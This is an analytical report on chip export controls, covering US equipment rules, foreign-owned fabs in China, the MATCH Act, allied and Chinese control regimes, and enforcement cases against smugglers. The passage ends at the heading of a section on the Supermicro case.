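Controls on equipment for advanced-node factories give a chipmaker a reason to separate its production lines on paper while sharing equipment between them in practice. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added eight new red flags to its guidance for exporters. One concerns a factory connected to an advanced-node factory by a bridge or tunnel, because wafers could move between the two.

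A buyer could also resell its equipment. One commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese foundries might sell part or all of a production line to a company making military products. BIS replied that such a transfer within China already needs authorisation, and that equipment suppliers usually have staff on site. These safeguards offer some protection, but less when other US controls force those staff to leave.

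### Parts and repairs

These rules do not remove machines that factories already have. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* says that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022, together with some domestic tools. Controls can affect those machines only through the parts, software and engineers that keep them working.

The end-use control covers spare parts as well as whole machines, and the limits on US persons keep many American engineers away from restricted plants. In December 2024 BIS clarified that a software key needs the same kind of licence as the product it unlocks, even if the key only renews access.

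These limits are much less effective if a foreign engineer can install a foreign part instead. One company commenting on the 2022 rule pointed out that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced-node factory in China could count as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Other commenters warned that foreign companies would redesign their machines to avoid American parts. The 2023 exemption for Americans at allied companies was partly a response to these comments.

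### Foreign-owned factories in China

The equipment controls also apply to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC's factories in China. Samsung makes 40% of its NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and 30% of its NAND in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*.

Until the end of 2025, these companies had validated end user (VEU) status, so suppliers could ship eligible goods to the listed factories without a licence for each shipment. BIS had expanded the programme in 2023 to cover most US-origin goods, software and technology for making chips at some foreign-owned factories.

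The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called validated end-user status an unfair advantage, since no American-owned factory in China had it. The agency said it would license goods to keep existing factories running, but did not intend to license expansion or better technology. It removed the Samsung and SK Hynix factories from the validated end-user list on 31 December 2025, including the Dalian plant, which was still listed under Intel's name. TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost its status on the same date.

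The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that revoking the Korean-owned plants' authorizations would bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year. The US government later gave Samsung and SK hynix annual licences instead (Tom's Hardware, *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*). It gave TSMC a similar licence, and TSMC said its suppliers do not need individual licences to ship to Nanjing (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*).

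| | VEU status | Annual licence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licence for each supplier | No | No, according to TSMC |
| Expiry | None fixed | End of each year |
| Limit on quantities | No annual limit | Yes |
| Expansion and upgrades | Possible within the listed goods | Not intended, under BIS policy |

Nam (2026) reports the quantity limits for SK Hynix in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. The yearly expiry is awkward because a factory may have to plan equipment purchases well over a year ahead.

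The ban on upgrades is less clear than BIS's statement suggested. In October 2026, Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Samsung was converting its Xi'an plant from chips of about 200 layers to 286 layers. Samsung aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month for the 286-layer chips by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix planned to go from 192 layers to 240 or more in Dalian, and one source said it had authorisation for up to 240.

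Both factories were already making NAND with well over 128 layers, the US limit for advanced-node NAND. The companies confirmed the upgrades and said they were consulting closely with Washington. Reuters could not determine to what extent US officials had licensed the equipment, and BIS referred Reuters to the 2025 policy. Either BIS has made exceptions, or the companies have upgraded with machines they already had or could buy elsewhere.

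US officials have been firmer about adding capacity. SK Hynix wants to equip an empty cleanroom in Dalian. The company describes this as using an existing building, but US officials see a possible expansion. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department refused to allow more American tools for this purpose, though the department had not formally denied a licence. SK Hynix argues that more production in Dalian would help pay for its planned expansion in the United States. According to unnamed sources, its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans two factories in New York costing about $45 billion. Solidigm has said only that it is considering sites worldwide and has not chosen one.

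The same report says the company was still negotiating a separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. By early November, less than two months remained before the 2026 licence ran out.

The strongest reasons for restricting these factories are that their trained staff could move to Chinese competitors and that Beijing has power over any plant on its territory. But restrictions can help those competitors directly. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese company on the Entity List, had 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for the whole of 2025. Reuters reports that it overtook Samsung, whose ability to refit its Xi'an factory had been limited by the controls. Slowing Samsung therefore seems a poor way for BIS to limit what Chinese chipmakers can do.

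### Chinese-made tools

Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Sales alone don't show how good the Chinese machines are, because Beijing encourages factories to buy them.

Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) gives better evidence on the quality of Chinese tools. In August 2026, three people familiar with the matter said Samsung and SK Hynix had been evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai company, for their factories in China. The companies feared that the United States might stop suppliers from servicing the Western machines there. Samsung denied testing AMEC's equipment for its China factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

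The trials had not led to any decision on wider use. But these companies probably saw some value in the machines, since they spent two years on them, and YMTC already uses AMEC equipment in production. Chinese suppliers have narrowed the gap with established foreign suppliers in etching, deposition and cleaning, often at prices 20–30% lower, but they still trail in advanced lithography and some inspection systems.

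That pattern makes EUV even more important to the controls. In December 2025, press reports described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. ASML took many years to turn a prototype into a machine that factories could rely on. A Chinese team might need less time, because it knows that the approach works and can hire people who have done it before.

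### The gaps between allied rules

US controls on a Chinese factory lose much of their effect if the factory can buy a similar Japanese or Dutch machine. Japan and the Netherlands have their own licensing rules for some advanced equipment, but these do not match the American ones. The largest remaining gap is in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography.

China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. According to one estimate in Hindustan Times, Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these make ordinary chips, but factories can use immersion machines for both ordinary and advanced chips. On a 28 nm chip, the tightest wiring has a pitch of about 90 nm, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. With repeated patterning, the same machine can help make a 7 nm chip.

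The main US proposal to close the gap is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, sets out how the Senate version would work:

- The US government would first try to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, within 150 days of the bill becoming law.
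- It could extend that period by up to 90 days under certain conditions.
- If diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself.
- Repairs, software updates and technical services at designated Chinese factories would also need licences, which officials would have a policy of denying.

According to amuse on X, the House version sets a period of 240 days, the same as the Senate's maximum. It also bars the government from using its waiver to accept allied rules that achieve less in practice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8.

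Supporters argue that the bill would make it harder for China to produce AI chips and put American and foreign toolmakers under the same rules. Its servicing provisions would probably have the quickest effect, because a ban on new sales would leave hundreds of DUV machines in place. But Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that a Chinese company would take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff and study how the equipment works.

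A ban on all immersion machines would also affect many chips that governments do not want to restrict. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

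I find the objection about 28 nm chips more persuasive than the one about competing technology, since Beijing is already paying for that technology and would probably continue if the bill failed. Congress could reduce the harm to ordinary chips by focusing on sales and servicing at factories known to make advanced-node chips. It would need to know which factories those are, and a company could still move machines between its buildings.

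The Dutch government and the European Commission are trying to stop the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. Some in the United States also argue that the bill would weaken the President's position in such talks by fixing in law what an ally must give up and by when.

The bill's chances improved sharply in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed, approved adding the measure to the annual defence bill, together with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but still has to pass this one, and the White House may yet ask for changes.

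## Chip controls in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China

The MATCH Act would push America's allies to copy American rules on chipmaking equipment. The allies already license much of the same trade under their own laws, which differ from the American ones in scope and purpose. China has a licensing system too, mostly for raw materials, and also tells its companies which American chips not to buy.

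### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many national control lists start from the list of arms and dual-use goods agreed by members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. Each member writes the list into its own law and decides its own licence applications. No member can veto another's exports or review them in advance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

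The members can change the list only by consensus, so a single objection keeps an item off it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook summary, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for items including lasers, cameras and parachutes, but none for chips.

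The other members can't easily remove Russia, which would neither vote for its own expulsion nor leave, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls. But a veto in Wassenaar only keeps an item off the shared list. Countries can still control the item under national law, and several began to do this together, an approach often called "Wassenaar minus one".

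### Parallel lists

In September 2024 BIS wrote this approach into the EAR. Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024) describes a licence requirement for all destinations, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. One of the new entries, 3E905, covers "technology" for making gate-all-around transistors, which means know-how such as process recipes, not the chips themselves.

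IBM has been developing a 2 nm gate-all-around process with the Japanese company Rapidus since 2022. Under 3E905, IBM would need a licence to send process data to Japan, even though Japan is an ally, but it can use the exception if Japan has an equivalent control. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS implements new controls on additive manufacturing* describes a general licence for gate-all-around work begun in certain partner countries by 6 September 2024, provided the company files annual reports.

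The exception gives other governments a reason to adopt similar controls, because their companies then get American know-how with less paperwork. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

The European Union could add items to its common list only to reflect international commitments. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states confirmed in May 2025 that they had accepted commitments outside Wassenaar's consensus decisions, and the European Commission used those commitments to create a "500 series" of EU-only entries. The series included chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. Since 20 November 2026 it has also included data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

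South Korea's entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, uses a number from the EU's 500 series and the same TPP limit of 6,000. But these lists differ from each other and from the American one. A data-centre chip equal to a quarter of an H100, with a TPP of 3,958 and a density of 19.4, is on the US and EU lists but not on South Korea's, which has no density test. Nvidia's standard RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285, is only on the US list.

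The table compares the main regimes. Prison terms are maximums unless marked otherwise.

| Regime | What it controls | Who decides | What triggers a licence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Powerful chips, chipmaking equipment | BIS, with other departments | Item, destination, user or use | 20 years; civil fine of twice the transaction's value |
| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech goods | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Listed item, with tighter rules for some buyers and places | 5 years for exports to restricted places |
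| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment | Foreign trade minister | Listed item leaving the EU | 6 years |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment, some know-how | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Listed item leaving Japan | 7 years, or 10 for items linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea (shipments) | Chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, chipmaking equipment | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | Listed item leaving South Korea | 5 years, or a fine of three times the goods' value |
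| South Korea (know-how) | National core technologies | Same ministry | Transfer abroad or foreign takeover | At least 3 years for leaks abroad |
| China | Gallium, germanium, rare earths and other dual-use items | Ministry of Commerce | Listed item, or a military user or use | Fine of up to ten times illegal turnover; prosecution |

### Taiwan

Taiwanese exporters need a permit to ship anything on Taiwan's list of "strategic high-tech commodities", which has long been modelled on the EU's list. In June 2025 the government added 601 foreign organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to a separate list of buyers. A Taiwanese company must now get a permit before it sells a listed item to Huawei or SMIC.

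This changed little for TSMC, which US law already barred from supplying Huawei. It matters more for smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials or equipment made with little American technology, because US law might not apply to them.

In October 2026 Taiwan still did not treat an unauthorised shipment of AI chips to China as a crime in itself, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to charge them under some other Taiwanese law. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the controlled list, partly because of commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, but he did not give a date.

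Offenders would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips costs several times that fine, so the prison term would have to be the main deterrent. The change would still help Washington, which can't police Taiwan itself, by letting Taiwanese police and courts act against smugglers without relying on a foreign law.

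Taiwan also limits where its companies may build their newest technology. In November 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which a factory abroad must stay at least two generations behind the best process in Taiwan. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's A16 process is closely related to its 2 nm process, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. TSMC may take its 3 nm process abroad only if A16 counts as a new generation rather than a version of 2 nm, because 3 nm is then two generations behind instead of one.

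The N-2 rule applies to friendly countries too, so it conflicts with Washington's wish to have leading-edge chips made in Arizona. The Kuomintang (KMT), Taiwan's main opposition party, wants to go further. *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports* (Wang and Shih, 2026) describes a planned bill that would limit the size of overseas factories and require the legislature's approval to export advanced chip technology to any country. The KMT and a smaller ally hold a majority in the legislature. A legislative vote may suit a decision about a $50 billion factory, but it would be a slow way to approve routine exchanges of process data between engineers.

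### The Netherlands

The Dutch order on chipmaking equipment is much shorter than its American counterpart. Article 2 of the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) forbids exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The exporter applies through Customs and names the final destination and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign or security policy requires it.

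The order does not name China, and machines bound for Taiwan or the United States also need permission. The government decides case by case which users present a risk. This approach is easier to defend diplomatically than a rule aimed at one country. It also avoids the American tests of headquarters and ownership, although officials still have to ask who owns the buyer.

The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, while BIS handles tens of thousands for all kinds of goods. ASML sells more than a hundred immersion machines a year, so one licence can presumably cover several machines. Because there are so few exporters, Dutch officials can get to know each one's customers in a way that BIS cannot.

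The Netherlands has extended the list in stages:

- **September 2023:** deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000 series and later models.
- **September 2024:** machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, such as the 1970i and 1980i.
- **April 2025:** certain measuring and inspection equipment, announced in the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), a notice named after the trade minister of the time.

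The United States had already begun to restrict ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines because they contained American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had trouble getting licences from both governments, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report drawing on Reuters. The Netherlands took over the licensing by adopting the relevant American wording.

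In November 2025 the more accurate DUV machines moved to the EU's new list. The less accurate ones stayed on the Dutch list, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out. If a German factory sells a used 1980i to a buyer in China, the Dutch order does not apply, because the machine leaves from Germany. EU law allows German officials to require a licence based on the Dutch list, but only if they learn of the sale and then tell the exporter that the machine may be meant for a use that threatens public security.

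The 2025 text also requires a licence for equipment designed to raise the output of a listed DUV machine by at least 1%. That is about three extra wafers an hour on a machine that processes 275. Such upgrades matter because a faster machine partly makes up for the extra exposures that repeated patterning requires.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act partly because it prefers case-by-case licensing to a blanket ban. The government's strongest argument may be that Dutch licensing, not American law, kept EUV machines out of China.

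### Japan

In July 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, used for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. Exporters can use broad standing licences for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but must apply separately for each sale to China. Like the Dutch order, the Japanese rule does not name China.

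Japan's controls matter because Nikon is ASML's only established rival in immersion lithography and Japanese companies lead in several other steps, such as coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. Without Japanese controls, a factory that was refused a Dutch machine could try to order a Japanese one with few American parts. Japan's list covers older immersion machines less fully than the proposed MATCH Act would, so the bill's sponsors want Japan to extend its controls.

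Japan has since amended its export order several times. A cabinet decision of November 2025 revised the list of goods, removed overlaps with other laws and added cases that need no licence, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a University of Liège bulletin on trade controls. In August 2026 Japan tightened its licensing of high-precision machine tools, which can make parts for aircraft and chipmaking equipment. *Japan officially implements new export control regulations on high-end machine tools* (2026), by the Chinese metals-market service SMM, reports that exporters now need approval for each case, approval takes 45 to 180 days, and officials often reject semiconductor uses. The report appeared only 22 days after the rule took effect, so the claim about rejections cannot be based on many completed cases.

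### South Korea

South Korea was slow to update its export list for AI chips. Until September 2026, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both TPP and link speed, the same combination that let Nvidia sell the H800 in China until 2023. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Yulchon, explains that a TPP of 6,000 is now enough on its own to require a licence. The amendment also added chipmaking equipment, including some lithography and deposition machines. It had no transition period, so companies had to reclassify their products by the day it took effect.

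South Korean exporters must now verify the buyer, the recipient, the end user and the intended use before they apply for a licence. If these facts change after they receive the licence, they must stop the shipment and consult officials. A new end user requires a new licence. If a Korean company sells AI chips to a distributor in Germany that later wants to pass them to a customer in Vietnam, the company must consult the Korean government before consenting. The rule sets no deadline for officials to reply and does not specify how exporters should check identities.

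South Korea focuses more on protecting know-how. Under its industrial technology law, the government designates "national core technologies", which include processes for making DRAM at 30 nm and below. A company that developed such a technology with public money needs approval to transfer it abroad. If it used only its own money, it must notify the ministry, which can still stop the transfer. For Samsung's upgrade of its factory in Xi'an, the American machines need US permission and the Korean process recipes come under Korean law.

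Seoul worries most about engineers who take chip technology with them when they change jobs. Prosecutors have indicted ten former Samsung employees on charges of leaking memory technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker, at an estimated cost of 5 trillion won. The Straits Times' *South Korea ramps up spy law to protect chip secrets from China* adds that half of the overseas technology leaks police detected in 2025 involved China.

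Until recently, South Korean courts could usually convict someone of espionage only for helping North Korea. Since 13 September 2026 the offence has covered all foreign countries, with a minimum sentence of three years, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s expanded espionage law takes effect*. The maximum is 30 years.

These laws protect manufacturing know-how, which licences for shipments cannot do. A factory that has bought DRAM machines legally still has to learn how to run them, and a few experienced engineers can save it years of trial and error. American law also punishes the theft of trade secrets, but the US controls on chips do little to help Samsung when a Korean engineer takes Korean know-how to China. Theft is hard to prove because a court has to separate the secrets an employee took from the skill any good engineer acquires in twenty years at work, and because employees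 may hide where they are going. A private investigator told Bloomberg of finding people who had supposedly left the industry "hunched over toolmaking blueprints".

### China's controls on materials

China controls exports under a 2020 law and more detailed regulations from 2024. It has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023. Gallium is used mainly in power and radio chips, so a shortage would harm production of those more than production of the silicon processors that US controls target. Germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and chip factories also use silicon-germanium layers to build gate-all-around transistors.

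China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, so it can restrict gallium exports at its own border. The United States needs elaborate tests of origin and equipment to control AI chips because most of them are made in Taiwan.

In December 2024 Beijing went beyond licensing and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in response to new American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. Reports of the suspension can give the impression that the minerals now move freely, but Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) points out that exporters still need licences. The position in early December 2026 is:

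- **Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States:** exporters need a licence. The ban remains suspended until 27 January 2027, after the extension reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).
- **Any dual-use item for the US military:** banned. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the suspension does not affect this part of the 2024 notice.
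- **Graphite to the United States:** stricter checks on users are also on hold until 27 January.
- **Rare earths:** China has required licences for seven of these metals since April 2025. The wider controls it announced that October are on hold until 10 January 2027.

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that the new dates roughly match the end of the tariff truce. China can thus bring the restrictions back quickly if talks fail. BIS used its affiliates rule in the same negotiations. Companies that depend on gallium, like those that depend on the affiliates rule staying suspended, cannot plan more than a few weeks ahead.

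China now uses several American techniques against Japan. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. Mondaq's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls On Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026) explains that a company in a third country can also be liable if it passes such goods on to Japan. The phrase "strengthen Japan's military" could cover sales to a civilian company whose products the military might later use, so it gives exporters less guidance than a TPP figure would.

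*China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) reports that Beijing added 20 Japanese organisations to its control list in June and put another 20 on a watch list because it could not verify how they would use the goods. The United States has long kept an Entity List and an Unverified List for the same two purposes.

Beijing has also restricted imports. In September 2026 it curbed imports from Japan of dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit silicon films, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. This hurts Japanese suppliers, rather than depriving Japanese factories of materials as export controls do, and pushes Chinese chipmakers towards domestic gas.

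### China's pressure on buyers

China has come closest to the hypothetical rule that no one may order advanced chips without authorisation, because its government has told its own companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips. From about August 2025 it effectively blocked purchases of the H20. In January 2026, in the same week that Washington cleared the way for conditional H200 sales, the Chinese authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip "unless necessary", according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*.

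The companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The government gave no reasons and published no rule, so the companies could not tell whether it intended a lasting ban, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers or was bargaining. Officials were considering exceptions for universities and research.

Beijing had reportedly approved H200 imports by March, and some orders went through. A Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The records suggest both a failure of the American controls and limits to the Chinese guidance.

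On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, who has long argued for these sales, returned as chief executive six days later, so Nvidia may reconsider.

China's guidance influences demand for chips, which US export controls barely affect. It can steer orders towards Huawei even when Washington permits exports. It also takes few resources to run, because large Chinese companies have strong reasons to obey an official's request. A legislator in a country with stronger courts could not easily copy this, since a buyer there could demand to see the rule and challenge it.

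### When one company answers to two governments

Most differences between these regimes create extra work but no real conflict. If a company in South Korea sells the quarter-size H100, Korean list controls do not apply to the chip but US law probably does, and the company can comply with both by getting an American licence. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. reportedly eases chip equipment export restriction for Samsung, SK hynix plants* (2025) says that Samsung and SK Hynix send Washington an annual plan of the types and quantities of equipment their Chinese factories need. The two companies can do this and still follow Korean rules on know-how.

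Companies are in a harder position when one of the two governments is China. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese organisations, and allows those organisations to sue. The November 2026 rule requires TSMC to refuse some Chinese orders, but a Chinese court or ministry could act against its factory in Nanjing. China's Commerce Ministry has called the rule a breach of the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. It has not so far used the sanctions law against a foundry for obeying BIS, perhaps because Chinese companies still need the chips that TSMC is allowed to sell them.

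Such a dispute can disrupt the supply of even simple chips, as it did with Nexperia, a Dutch company whose chips for cars and appliances fall far below the limits in 3A090. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the US Entity List, and in September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Within days the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, citing concerns about its management and the loss of know-how. China then barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China, so carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

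## Smuggling, rented computing power and enforcement

Licensing works when companies classify their goods honestly and wait for permission. US officials can refuse a licence to ship AI servers to Shanghai, but a smuggler can order the same servers for a warehouse in another country and send them on from there. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often avoid the export controls by renting servers abroad.

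### How a breach comes to light

The seller has the first chance to notice a false order. It checks the buyer against the US restricted lists and looks for warning signs, such as a new company placing a very large order. Name checks fail if the buyer uses another name. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer that BIS said was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier report that exports to an associated organisation continued after Cadence's legal team spotted the connection. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

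Customs officers can stop a suspicious shipment, but they start from the exporter's own description of its contents. Trade and sales figures can also be misleading. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18% of its revenue but shipped less than 2% there. The difference arose because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so it is not a measure of smuggling.

BIS also sends officers abroad to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks can happen before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In China, BIS must arrange them through the Commerce Ministry. Under a policy from October 2022, a company can go on the Unverified List if its government holds up a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

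BIS completed roughly 1,500 checks on all kinds of controlled goods in fiscal 2023. It has 25 export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, so each would have to do about 60 checks a year to match that number without help from agents based in the United States.

The quality of end-use checks is also in doubt. In May, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had no documented process for these checks and did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable result (Commerce OIG, 2026). BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations, according to the inspector general's summary. A second audit in June examined checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026). For the open cases the auditors reviewed, managers had not made sure that anyone had carried out the check.

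Other leads come from competitors, employees and companies that report their own violations. Banks may also see large sums pass through a company with hardly any business. Outside laboratories can help too, as they did with the TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processors.

### Fines and prosecutions

BIS can fine a company without proving that it meant to break the law. The Justice Department has to prove a wilful violation to win a criminal conviction, which can bring up to 20 years in prison.

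BIS's penalty guidelines give companies a strong reason to report their own violations. The table shows the highest starting point officials can use for a civil fine, as a share of the transaction's value, when the transaction is large enough for its value to set the limit.

| | Company reported itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Half the value | The full value |
| Egregious case | The full value | Twice the value |

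Two recent cases fall in opposite corners of the table. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), Bosch disclosed about $72.4 million of unlicensed shipments to Huawei and its affiliates and agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half their value. Applied Materials agreed to pay twice the value of its shipments. Self-reporting explains only part of the difference, because BIS also weighs how serious the conduct was.

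BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 says civil and criminal penalties rose 18-fold to about $324 million in calendar 2025. Kessler (2026), the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, called earlier penalties "anemic" in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee. An 18-fold rise implies a starting figure of about $18 million. But Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023, so the comparison seems to rest on one weak year.

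### Staff and budget

BIS has a small staff for the amount of trade it polices. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Export Enforcement had 247 of the 2024 positions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Most of the growth went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American networks, while the part of BIS that handles licences gained one position in eleven years.

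BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026 (BIS, 2025). *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave it $235 million and that BIS then asked for $450 million for 2027. This request would raise the number of positions to 1,077. It includes 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).

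Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties in 2025 exceeded BIS's whole budget for 2026, which gives his claim some support. But the largest fines come from established companies that can pay them. Agents who pursue smugglers will often find shell companies with no money to pay a fine. That work may do more for national security than another large settlement, though it will bring in less money.

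GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 290 agents is the right number, or whether some of the money would be better spent on licensing or on following up the checks that BIS already makes.

### The Houston case

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges in a case that prosecutors made public on 8 December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The US attorney in Houston called this the first AI diversion case to end in a conviction, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

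Press accounts differ on how much agents stopped. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports both that about $50 million of chips reached China and that agents stopped the full $160 million, which cannot both be true. KEDT's account makes more sense, because it quotes the US attorney as saying that agents seized millions of dollars' worth and prevented about $100 million more from leaving. At $30,000 each, $50 million would buy about 1,700 chips.

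The supplier could have found reasons to question the sale, because Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it began buying and more than $50 million of its funding came through wire transfers linked to China. Because the sale took place inside the United States, it normally needed no licence. The hypothetical ban on unauthorised orders would have required Hsu to apply before buying, which is one advantage over the real rules. However, he might have lied on the application, as he did on the shipping documents.

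Prosecutors announced charges against two other men at the same time. Agents had seized more than $30 million of equipment in New Jersey in May 2025, after an undercover agent visited a warehouse there.

### The Supermicro case

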